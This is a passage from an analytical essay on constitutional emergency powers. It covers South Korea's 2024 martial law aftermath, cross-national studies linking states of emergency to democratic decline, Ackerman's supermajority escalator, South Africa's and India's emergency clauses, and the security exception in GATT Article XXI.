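This decision gives future courts a clear precedent, and Won regards it as a vital safeguard. But the court took 111 days to rule, so it could punish the abuse, not prevent it. The president had also already lost control of the army by then, whereas the Philippine judges in *Javellana* faced a president who still commanded his.

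### The criminal trials

On 19 February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. The court found that Yoon sent troops to the Assembly to paralyse it and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Both sides appealed, and prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027.

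Another of Yoon's sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for offences that included denying ministers their right to deliberate. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon also falsified the official proclamation to hide this, later destroyed the document, and used his security forces to resist arrest. In the drone case, the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23. He has one final acquittal, on a charge of lying about how he had planned the cabinet meeting.

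These are heavy penalties, but the earlier prosecutions had not deterred Yoon. Chun's final sentence was life in prison, but a presidential pardon freed him in December 1997, about two years after his arrest. A president who expects to succeed may give little weight to a penalty that falls only on rulers who lose power.

### Changes to the law

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from its grounds during martial law unless the Speaker lets them in, and to forbid anyone to obstruct members trying to enter. Yoon's blockade was already unconstitutional, so another prohibition might not stop a president like him. It could still help the officers at the gate, who in 2024 had to choose between obeying a military decree and letting members in.

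Changing Article 77 takes 200 votes in the Assembly and a referendum. In September 2026 the governing Democratic Party set up a task force on constitutional amendment, as Son (2026) reports in *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*. The opposition suspected the party wanted to let Lee run again. The Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, replied that Article 128 rules this out, according to IANS's *South Korea's National Assembly speaker vows push for constitutional revision* (2026). Under that article, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. El Salvador had no such protection when Bukele's party abolished his term limit.

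Cho wants to hold the main discussions in 2027, when no national election is due. On 3 December 2026 Lee was still promising safeguards "including constitutional reform" (Ji, 2026, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*). For now, Article 77 sets no expiry date for martial law, no deadline for the president to obey a vote by the Assembly to lift it, and no limit on how soon he can declare it again.

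## What comparative data show about emergencies and democratic decline

Individual cases, such as Yoon's roughly six hours of martial law and Marcos's more than eight years, show how an emergency can damage a democracy but not how often it does. Researchers have compared emergencies across many countries, and their main estimate is that a democracy is 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises and leaders behind the declarations probably account for part of that association. Emergencies declared over natural disasters and the pandemic seem to have done much less harm to democracy on average.

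### What the clauses contain and what predicts their use

About nine in ten constitutions now have an emergency clause, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, traces how the clauses have changed.

| Provision | Earlier share | Share in 2017 |
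|---|---|---|
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| A national disaster is a named trigger | 7% (1950) | 38% |
| The emergency has a set length, and the legislature controls extensions | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

Checks have become more common, but only about one clause in seven expressly rules out what Hindenburg did in July 1930.

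Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index from 0 to 1 to compare emergency clauses. Three of its six parts measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve, and how many triggers the constitution lists. The other three measure the government's added powers to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. Voigt (2021) reports in *Contracting for Catastrophe* that the average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

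Countries without an emergency clause in their constitution declare emergencies more often than countries with one, and usually do so under ordinary statutes. The data therefore do not support the worry that having a clause encourages leaders to declare emergencies. But only about a tenth of countries lack a clause, and *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) bases the comparison on descriptive statistics, so these countries may differ from the rest in other ways that matter.

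Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, find that among countries with an emergency clause, governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters if the rules make it easy. They find no such pattern after political turmoil, when a declaration is more likely if there is also an economic crisis. Strict rules on declaring emergencies may therefore have the least effect when a leader has the most to gain from abusing the powers.

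### The estimated risk of decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney were the first to test statistically whether states of emergency are associated with democratic decline. They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 3,000 experts assess political institutions. As they explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), over about forty years the ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They compared democracies with and without an emergency, adjusting for conditions such as economic development and inequality.

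*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under an emergency. Its second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. Both versions cover the same number of democracies and the same years, so the increase probably comes from a change in the coding or the statistical model, not from new cases. Both found that erosion was more likely under an emergency, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

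Both figures are relative increases. Suppose a democracy without an emergency has a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year. A 75% increase would raise that chance to 7%, and a 59% increase would raise it to about 6.4%, so most years under an emergency would still pass without the start of a decline.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that when a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases. They give no matching figure for declines without an emergency, and most of those may also have ended in collapse.

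Whether democracy declines after an emergency seems to depend heavily on the cause. Peltz's conference paper *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, finds that democracy declined after emergencies over man-made domestic events but not after those over natural disasters. It also finds that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, opposition parties could investigate the government, and the emergency clause was well designed. The second finding favours Kelsen and Rossiter over Posner and Vermeule, who would expect legal limits to add little. But countries with independent judges and an active opposition are usually healthier democracies in other respects too, and those other strengths may protect them instead.

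### Crises and intentions as hidden causes

Emergencies and democratic decline can be correlated even if emergencies do no harm. In the invented example below, researchers observe a total of 500 years of democratic government across various countries. The chance of decline is 30% in a year of severe conflict and 5% in a calm year, whether or not the government declares an emergency.

| Type of year | Declines with an emergency | Declines without an emergency |
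|---|---|---|
| Severe conflict | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Calm | 2 of 40 (5%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| All years | 26 of 120 (22%) | 24 of 380 (6%) |

Comparing years within the same row, which requires measuring conflict, shows that emergencies made no difference to the risk. The risk in the bottom row is more than three times as high in emergency years because governments declare most of their emergencies during conflicts, and here it is the conflicts that damage democracy.

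Lührmann and Rooney can adjust for a country's income, but a leader's intentions are harder to allow for because no dataset records them. Marcos planned martial law long before he declared it, so the declaration reflected his intentions as well as helping him carry them out. Without an emergency clause, he might have tried another way of staying in power. Timing is also a problem, because Hungary and El Salvador had lost their main checks on the government before their long emergencies began. Some of the later decline might have happened anyway.

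The ratings could also exaggerate the association. Experts consider the freedom to hold public meetings when they rate how democratic a country is, so an emergency that bans meetings might by itself lower the country's rating, which might then recover when the emergency ends. Lührmann and Rooney describe the association fairly cautiously. In 2019 they compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker, and they wrote for a general audience that emergencies "coincide" with decline.

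The Israel Democracy Institute chose five countries that had been stable democracies and had become much less democratic. Its study can show how governments used emergency powers during the decline, but because it includes only countries that declined, it cannot show how many similar countries had an emergency and recovered.

The same difficulty affects research on whether the clauses protect people's rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, summarise two studies with conflicting results. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less repressive if the constitution provided for emergencies. Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that during domestic unrest there were more human rights abuses where the clause placed tighter limits on the executive.

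Keith and Poe's result could hold even if each strict clause prevents some abuse. Countries with a history of abuse have the strongest reason to write strict clauses, as the Philippines did in 1987. If some of the conditions behind the earlier abuse persist, strict clauses will be most common where abuse is most common.

### Natural disasters as a test

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt test whether the powers in a country's emergency clause predict how many people died in disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. Governments do not choose when an earthquake happens, so studying disasters helps them get closer to cause and effect. The main analysis has 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and it adjusts for the number of people affected, income, population, type of government and region.

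Bjørnskov and Voigt expected stronger emergency powers to save lives in disasters, but found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more of these powers. They estimate that a 0.1 rise in the part of the index that measures those powers is associated with about 8% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of the association. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power.

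Their evidence for that explanation is weak. If governments were abusing emergency powers, one would expect more deaths where they had declared an emergency, but declaring one made no detectable difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that their estimate of this effect is imprecise, and that some governments may use the powers well while others abuse them. Another problem is that countries do not adopt their constitutions at random, even though the timing of disasters is close to random. Countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse building codes or less competent officials. Bjørnskov and Voigt show that disaster-prone countries do not write more permissive clauses, which rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others open.

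The study also concludes that human rights suffer more after disasters where an emergency is easy to declare. In its main results on side effects, however, neither human rights measure shows a statistically significant effect of this kind, and the democracy score moves slightly in the other direction. The study gives a reason to doubt that broad emergency powers save lives, but little evidence about whether they lead to dictatorship.

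Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) introduced a dataset of the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. In his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, he uses 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments to test whether strong emergency powers make conflict more likely. Conflict might itself lead a country to strengthen those powers, so he relies on differences in their strength that come from how specific each constitution is. He assumes that specificity affects conflict only through the strength of emergency powers.

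Rooney finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke conflicts. If so, leaders sometimes help cause the crises that lead to emergencies, as the drone flights that Yoon approved over North Korea also suggest. But the result assumes that countries with detailed constitutions don't differ in other ways that affect how they deal with their neighbours, which may not hold. Rooney also measures only conflict and terrorism, so he does not test whether democracy declines.

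### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which made governments' choices easier to compare. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, count 99 governments that had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. Governments were more likely to declare one if it would give them more powers. A rise of 0.1 in the measure of those powers more than doubled the odds of a declaration on a given day. Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates also show that declarations became more likely as recorded infections rose, although they conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

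Many governments could act without declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose emergency clauses offered few extra powers, 79% declared an emergency if the executive had little ordinary power to rule by decree, compared with 41% if it had a lot. India imposed a strict national lockdown through executive orders and never declared a state of emergency. Studies that compare countries with and without a declaration would group India with those without one, although its government was using much the same powers as governments that had declared an emergency.

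Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* classified 48 countries as being at high risk of democratic decline. But according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, later assessments suggest that the pandemic did not add to the global decline of democracy in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021, though it made existing problems worse in some countries. V-Dem data in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* show that 83 states had no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier.

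The roughly one hundred emergency declarations during the pandemic caused no visible drop in democracy, which would be surprising if declaring an emergency were very dangerous in itself. This suggests that much of the association Lührmann and Rooney found comes from the kinds of crisis and leader that usually lead to emergencies. It also fits Peltz's finding about natural disasters. But a pandemic gives a government less excuse than a rebellion to jail its opponents, so the result may not apply to emergencies declared over political violence.

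Courts and legislatures may also have limited the damage. The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argue in *The Bound Executive* that courts, legislatures and regional governments restrained national executives in many countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt are less optimistic, pointing out that dozens of lawsuits against a government can also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both views can be true, and the important question for democracy is whether governments obeyed when they lost. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that courts in some countries forced governments to withdraw measures, including some quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

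Bjørnskov and Voigt also tested whether governments used declared emergencies against the press. They recorded 132 events, such as arrests of journalists and crackdowns on "fake news", and found that governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such actions than those that had not. The content of the emergency clause did seem to matter in autocracies. Journalists were arrested in 16% of autocracies whose clauses gave the government few extra powers, compared with 52% of those whose clauses gave it many. Democracies showed no clear difference.

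### Unlawful emergencies

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined whether governments obeyed their own emergency rules. Of 853 declarations, they judged 115, or about 13%, to be unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding its powers during it, or keeping it going too long. Violations were more common in autocracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

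In the much smaller group of 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, an emergency was more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. This seems to count against divided authority, but it does not show that a second chamber makes governments behave worse. The difference may arise partly because each additional requirement is one more that a government can break. If two presidents declare an emergency without asking the senate, only the one whose constitution requires the senate's consent has acted unlawfully.

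The pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, find that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that both a stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses raised the risk. Yet *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, describes a study by Lewkowicz and colleagues in which countries with a stronger rule of law had a lower risk of democratic backsliding.

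These results are compatible if breaking emergency rules and dismantling a democracy are largely separate. Democracies bind their governments with more rules, and a government in a hurry can break one without meaning to stay in power. An autocrat whose constitution already permits almost everything has less need to break it. A government can also dismantle a democracy while following the emergency rules. El Salvador's Assembly approved each extension with the majority the constitution required, so a count of procedural violations could miss one of the clearest cases of a ruling party using emergency powers while it removed the limits on its own rule.

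## Designing the clause with rising majorities, expiry dates and divided authority

El Salvador's governing bloc followed the voting rule for emergencies and still prolonged one for years, because every renewal required the same number of votes. A supermajority escalator requires a larger majority for each renewal than for the last. Ackerman proposed one in 2004, together with rules on information, compensation and the courts. He was responding to terrorist attacks like those of September 2001, which he thought could cause panic but not destroy the state. He wanted the government to have enough power to prevent a second attack and reassure the public, but only for a few months.

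### Ackerman's proposal

Under Ackerman's proposal, the government could declare an emergency only after an attack that killed many civilians and made further large attacks likely. He rejects the looser trigger of a "clear and present danger" because security services always report serious threats, and outsiders cannot check secret reports. Some people suggested a fixed threshold to him, such as a thousand deaths, but he preferred to let politicians judge whether an attack was large enough, since the legislature could reject a declaration within days.

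| Stage | Votes needed | Length | Longest total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts alone | none | one week if the legislature is sitting, otherwise two | half a month |
| First approval | simple majority | two or three months | 3.5 months |
| Second approval | 60% | two months | 5.5 months |
| Third approval | 70% | two months | 7.5 months |
| Every later approval | 80% | two months each | no limit |

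The government acts alone only until the legislature can meet. After that, repeated votes force politicians to defend the emergency in public. Ackerman gives reasons for also raising the majority required at each vote. Detention without the usual evidence does more harm the longer it lasts. A governing party can tell voters not to change leaders in a crisis, but this is less convincing when the emergency depends on opposition votes. And a president who will soon need those votes has a reason to use his powers carefully.

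The escalator also helps legislators who have doubts but fear looking weak after an attack. They can vote for the emergency at first, when a simple majority is certain anyway, and against it later, when fewer votes can end it. Ackerman cites a scorecard of 15 civil liberties votes in the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks, in which 115 House members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80% of the votes. Only 88 would be needed to defeat an extension that required an 80% majority. Their votes on other bills are only a rough guide to how they would vote on an emergency.

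When an emergency ends, the threshold for declaring a new one starts at the level the old one had reached and falls by ten percentage points every two months. Without this rule, a government that failed to get the 70% needed to extend an emergency could declare a new one the next day with a simple majority.

Ackerman saw that a government that needed opposition votes would be tempted to hide its mistakes. He therefore proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing majority would choose one. The committees would see every document immediately, decide what to publish, and report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency, another committee led by the opposition would have a year to publish an inquiry. The only constitution he found with a comparable rule was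 Ethiopia's, which creates a board to publish the names of people arrested and the reasons for their arrest.

Ackerman would compensate innocent detainees from the security services' own budget. He compares them to landowners, whom the state must pay when it takes their land for a road. The cost would also encourage the services to find out which prisoners they had arrested by mistake. He concedes that the services might expect the legislature to cover the bill, but thinks the risk that it would not would still influence them. The United States paid surviving Japanese American detainees $20,000 each after 1988. He calculates that, allowing for interest, this was worth $3.36 a day in 1945 money for a two-year detention.

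Ackerman doubts that courts could usefully second-guess a declaration in the first days after an attack, so their main task would be to enforce the vote count. If a president tried to continue an emergency after a vote of 75 to 25 when the law required 80, judges could rule against him without assessing the threat. They would also begin hearing detainees' cases as soon as the emergency legally ended.

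During the emergency, prosecutors would have to bring each detainee before a judge quickly and state the grounds for suspicion. For the first 45 or 60 days, the detainee could not contest the evidence. Lawyers could visit detainees throughout, mainly to prevent torture, which would remain absolutely forbidden. If the government lacked evidence when the period ended, it would have to release the detainee and could not simply arrest him again under the emergency powers.

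The length of detention it allows is the least attractive part of Ackerman's plan. The Philippine constitution of 1987 gives the authorities three days to charge people detained under a suspension of habeas corpus. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) argues that security services surprised by an attack may be unable to find evidence they already hold. A judge who freed someone for lack of that evidence might be blamed for the next attack. These risks could justify some delay, but Ackerman says he would accept a shorter period.

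### How the votes would work out

The next table applies the escalator to three legislatures from the Hungarian and Salvadoran cases, assuming that all governing members and nobody else vote for renewal. Each total is a share of all members, rounded up.

| Legislature | Governing seats | Votes for 60%, 70% and 80% | Latest end of the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, elected 2022 | 135 of 199 (67.8%) | 120, 140, 160 | after 5.5 months |
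| El Salvador, elected 2021 | 64 of 84 (76.2%) | 51, 59, 68 | after 7.5 months |
| El Salvador, elected 2024 | 54 of 60 (90%), without allies | 36, 42, 48 | never |

Orbán's coalition would have cleared 60% but would have needed five opposition votes to reach 70%. Amending Hungary's constitution takes two-thirds of parliament, or 133 votes, so the coalition could instead have abolished the escalator with two votes to spare. A government can extend an emergency with the votes needed either to renew it or to change the rule, whichever is fewer. A 70% or 80% requirement therefore adds no protection against a party that can amend the constitution alone, unless the constitution forbids amendments during an emergency.

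The escalator of rising majorities might have made the most difference in El Salvador in 2022. The governing bloc was four votes short of 80%, so without opposition support the emergency declared that March would have ended by November. The bloc could not have changed the rule quickly, because until 2025 a newly elected Assembly had to confirm each constitutional amendment. But the emergency was popular, so four opposition deputies might have voted to extend it, and the judges whom the bloc had installed in 2021 might not have enforced the limit. The escalator would have come too late after the 2024 election.

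The effect of a required percentage also depends on whether it refers to all members or only to those who vote. The last two extensions of martial law in Mindanao passed by 240 votes to 27 and 235 to 28. Each had the support of about 90% of those voting, but only about three-quarters of all members of Congress. A rule requiring 80% of all members would have stopped both extensions, though the government might then have persuaded more of its supporters to attend. Counting all members also removes a reason to arrest opponents before a vote.

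The threshold for a new emergency can fall too quickly. If a party with 67.8% of the seats lost a vote that required 70%, it could wait four months until a simple majority was enough again, then start a new emergency. By repeating this, it could hold emergency powers for 5.5 of every 9.5 months. Requiring a new attack each time would prevent this, but requiring only "disorder" would not.

### South Africa's two steps

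Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution contains what Ackerman calls the first supermajority escalator in any constitution. It was a reaction to the long states of emergency under which apartheid governments had ruled. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last up to three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members. Every later one needs 60% of all members, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before the vote. Courts can rule on whether a declaration or extension is valid.

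The threshold stops rising at 60%, or 240 of the 400 seats. Ackerman pointed out that the African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely. The rule became a constraint only when the party's support declined, to 230 seats in 2019 and 159 in 2024. But the drafters were right to make the rule harder to change than to meet, since amending section 37 takes two-thirds of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces.

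In March 2020 the South African government responded to the pandemic by declaring a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute, rather than a state of emergency under section 37. A minister renewed it month by month until April 2022, without any vote in the Assembly. Because there was no state of emergency, people could still challenge the restrictions under the full Bill of Rights. But the constitution's limit on the length of emergencies never applied, and the government restricted movement and trade for two years.

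### India's Emergency and the 44th Amendment

In June 1975 the High Court at Allahabad found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral wrongdoing and annulled her election to parliament. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her appeal but barred her from voting in parliament. On the night of 25 June the president declared an emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance". Her cabinet learned of it the next morning.

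Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and the government censored the press. Over the next 21 months the authorities arrested more than 100,000 people, about 35,000 of them under a law that allowed detention without trial. Officials also pressed or forced millions of people to be sterilised.

While many of Gandhi's opponents were in jail, parliament changed the constitution to protect her. The 38th Amendment barred courts from reviewing the declaration of an emergency. The 39th declared her election valid and took disputes over a prime minister's election away from the ordinary courts. In November 1975 the Supreme Court struck down the part that validated her election, but it upheld the election itself because parliament had also rewritten the electoral law retroactively. The 42nd Amendment, passed in 1976, lengthened parliament's term from five years to six and was meant to stop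 courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. Parliament also used an existing emergency power twice to postpone the general election, by a year each time.

India's president had suspended the right to ask a court to enforce the constitutional guarantee of life and personal liberty. Nine high courts held that detainees could still challenge unlawful detention, but in April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*. The ruling left detainees with no remedy even if the police had arrested them out of malice or without following the detention law. The dissenting judge, H. R. Khanna, was next in line to be chief justice, but the government passed him over.

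Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. The new government secured the 44th Amendment in 1978, which rewrote the emergency clause:

- Armed rebellion replaced "internal disturbance" as a trigger, alongside war and external aggression.
- The president can declare an emergency only after the cabinet has advised it in writing.
- Both houses must approve within one month and again every six months. Approval takes a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting. Before 1978, one approval by simple majority had been enough to continue an emergency indefinitely.
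- A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency, and a tenth of its members can demand a special sitting to vote on this.
- The government can no longer suspend the right to enforce the guarantee of life and personal liberty in court.

The amendment also restored the five-year parliamentary term and removed the ban on courts reviewing an emergency declaration. No government declared a national emergency in the next four decades.

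The new majority alone would probably not have stopped Gandhi, whose party had won 68% of the seats in the lower house (352 of 518) in 1971. The new trigger would have hindered her more, because in June 1975 India had protests and strikes but no armed rebellion. Ackerman says he had Gandhi's case in mind when he insisted on an actual attack. Access to the courts might have helped detainees most, if the judges had been willing to use their power.

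Even after the 44th Amendment, Parliament can still amend the constitution during an emergency and extend its own term by a year at a time, as it did under Gandhi. Under Ackerman's escalator, her party would have fallen short of the 70% required in December 1975, but it had already passed the 38th and 39th Amendments by August. A ban on amendments from the first day of the emergency would have mattered more than a time limit of several months.

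### What each device can do

An expiry date ends an emergency if nobody acts, whereas in the United States emergencies continue when Congress does nothing. Ackerman thinks an expiry date alone would make presidents press for a vote that they are now happy for Congress to skip. But expiry leaves the decision to whoever controls the vote, so it does little against a disciplined majority. An absolute limit would bind even a united majority. Poland allows its president to declare an emergency for up to 90 days and parliament to extend it once, for up to 60. Ackerman objects that the danger may outlast the limit, which invites the government to break the law.

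A rising threshold gives a veto to smaller and smaller minorities: just over 40% of the seats at the second vote, just over 30% at the third and just over 20% after that. This helps most in legislatures where the government has a secure majority but faces a substantial opposition. The opposition has no veto if it has won only a few seats or if the government can choose which opposition members may sit.

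Dividing authority prevents leaders from giving themselves emergency powers. A Roman consul could not name himself dictator, and Indian prime ministers now need their cabinet's written advice for an emergency to be proclaimed. The division is weak if one party controls both bodies or one office appoints the other. Gandhi chose her own ministers, so the Indian rule might have delayed her by only a few hours. Ackerman's oversight committees are harder for the government to control because most of their members must come from parties outside it. The opposition could investigate abuses even while it lacked the votes to end the emergency.

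Bans on amending the constitution or delaying elections during an emergency limit what a ruler can gain by falsely declaring one. A leader gains far more from a false emergency if he can use it to make his rule permanent. Ackerman would forbid the government to use emergency powers to revise the basic laws on the legislature, executive and courts. Poland's constitution prohibits changes to the constitution and the electoral laws during an emergency, and Romania's prohibits constitutional revision. Violations of such bans are easy to detect, but someone still has to enforce them. The Philippine Supreme Court found that voters had not properly ratified Marcos's constitution, but allowed it to remain in force.

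Elections are harder to regulate. A fixed date keeps the government answerable to voters, but a war may make voting impossible in part of the country. Ackerman tentatively suggests a single delay of six months, with 80% approval. Germany extends parliament's term until six months after a state of defence ends. This ensures that a parliament exists to end the emergency, but it also lets the governing parties avoid voters for as long as they prolong the emergency. Poland's constitution forbids elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards. In 2020 critics accused the government of refusing to declare an emergency over the pandemic so that it could hold that spring's presidential election on time.

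### Objections to making emergencies routine

Ackerman predicted that his escalator of rising majorities would end nearly all emergencies within six or eight months. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reply that if a major attack occurred every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would still spend a tenth of the time under emergency rule. They also think politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people, for example, few would want to tell the victims' families that it was not serious enough.

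Ackerman answers that politicians who support an emergency must also face constituents angry about curfews and arrests. In El Salvador this anger has not been enough, because many more people feel safer than have had a relative arrested. The trigger and the rising threshold would have to provide most of the restraint.

Tribe and Gudridge also draw on research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggesting that groups whose members largely agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate. Repeated votes might therefore push doubters towards the majority. Ackerman replies that Sunstein studied juries, while legislators are used to pressure. He adds that nobody expects the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto to produce more overrides. The votes on martial law in Mindanao give his reply some support, since the number in favour fell slightly each time.

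Their objection about the content of the powers is harder to answer, because a law that lists emergency powers in advance may not fit the next crisis, but a legislature that chooses them after an attack will do so in a panic. Ackerman would authorise curfews, evacuations and border controls, forbid deliberate government disinformation, and leave surveillance for others to decide. A list written in advance seems safer, because legislators can add a missing power by ordinary law and would have to defend the addition publicly.

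Ackerman also wants a single vote on the whole package of powers, so that voters can see who supported it. The law professor David Cole objects that different powers need different time limits. Hungary's experience supports Cole, since the emergency was harder to end because so many unrelated rules depended on it. A legislature could keep Ackerman's single vote for detention and other restrictions on liberty, and give technical measures their own expiry dates.

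### Whether the proposal defeats itself

Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment was unrealistic in the United States, so he proposed an ordinary statute. Vermeule argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. Ackerman assumes that after an attack presidents will seize opportunities for power and frightened legislators will grant them. But the same legislators could repeal the statute's rising-majority requirement by simple majority, and the same president would urge them to do it. Posner and Vermeule restate this argument in *Inside or Outside the System?*

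The argument is correct about the votes. If a statute requires 80% for an extension but 51% can repeal it, the real threshold is 51%. Ackerman had acknowledged the danger in 2004, when he wrote that a majority might repeal the law in a panic or pass another law to get around it.

The statute could still help. Legislators would have to take a separate, conspicuous decision to repeal it, and if they did nothing, the emergency would end. Even frightened legislators sometimes limit the powers they grant. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the September 11 attacks, it gave some of the most controversial provisions a four-year expiry date. Legislators may also be calmer by the time of the 60% vote, months after the attack. The statute would be weakest in the first weeks, when it requires only a simple majority anyway.

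Posner and Vermeule's objection is much weaker against a rule in a constitution that one party cannot amend alone, as in South Africa today. But a government that benefits from loose emergency powers has little reason to enact such a rule. India adopted its rule after the people who had abused the old powers lost office, South Africa after they had to negotiate their departure, and the Philippines after an uprising. These cases suggest that such reforms are possible, but often only after the old powers have been abused.

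### Ending a real emergency too early

At the 80% stage, 21 members of a 100-seat legislature can end an emergency that the other 79 consider necessary. The 21 might misjudge the danger or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes, and some might even sympathise with the attackers. In Germany the Nazis won 230 of the 608 seats in July 1932, or about 38%. A rising majority requirement would have let them block emergency measures that the other parties wanted to use against Nazi violence from the 70% stage on.

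Ackerman accepts that a legislature could reasonably choose longer periods, a slower rise in the required majority or a final threshold below 80%. He expects that repeated devastating attacks would persuade even most of the opposition to support an extension. He leaves open whether the escalator should apply to wars. Canada's Emergencies Act distinguishes four kinds of emergency and requires renewal after 30 days for threats to public order, 60 for international emergencies, 90 for natural disasters and 120 for war. A rising majority seems most useful for public order emergencies, where the government is most likely to treat its opponents as the threat.

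The harm a veto does also depends on what the government can do without emergency powers. When the Hungarian opposition refused to fast-track the pandemic bill in 2020, the government was delayed by only a week. Police can still investigate and arrest suspects after an emergency ends, and the legislature can pass new laws. A drafter who fears a sudden gap could add a short winding-down period, in which existing measures continue but the government cannot issue new ones or detain more people.

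### Evasion through ordinary law

A review in The New York Review of Books of Ackerman's later book objected that officials could still claim extraordinary powers under other laws. South Africa's pandemic restrictions show how easily officials can do this. In India, a 1980 statute allows the government to detain people for up to a year without trial, whether or not it has declared an emergency.

Ackerman recognised the problem and proposed that the new law repeal powers that overlap with it. At a minimum, the government's ordinary powers should be clearly weaker than its emergency powers, or no president would bother to ask for a declaration. He also wanted Congress to review every security law and decide which provisions should apply only during an emergency.

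Tribe and Gudridge suspect that much useful counter-terrorism work, such as translating and comparing intelligence, needs narrow powers that are always available. For this reason, some powers belong in permanent law. A drafter can identify them by asking whether the legislature would accept the power in normal times, with normal court review. If it would not, the power should be subject to the emergency clause's vote and expiry date, whatever the government calls the situation. If the time limit applies only to a "state of emergency", the government can avoid it by calling the crisis something else.

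## Security exceptions and derogations in agreements between states

A government that invokes an emergency clause in its own constitution may face a parliament or a court that can overrule it. No body has comparable power over states, and a judgment against a powerful state may have no effect. States still put emergency clauses in treaties because few would sign binding rules they could not set aside in a war. Trade law has a security exception, and states disagree about whether anyone may review its use. Human rights treaties allow derogation, a temporary suspension of some obligations. A state must declare the suspension and give notice of it, and certain rights stay in force.

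### GATT Article XXI

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), drafted in 1947, is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI(b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article requires no compensation and sets no time limit.

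The dispute is over what the words "which it considers" in GATT Article XXI apply to. If they apply only to the need for the action, a panel of judges can check whether there is a war or emergency. If they also apply to the existence of a war or emergency, Article XXI is a self-judging clause, meaning that the party invoking it decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

The American officials who proposed the wording in 1947 had disagreed among themselves. According to the WTO panel report in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), some wanted the United States to keep full freedom of action, while others feared that other countries would abuse such freedom and wreck the agreement.

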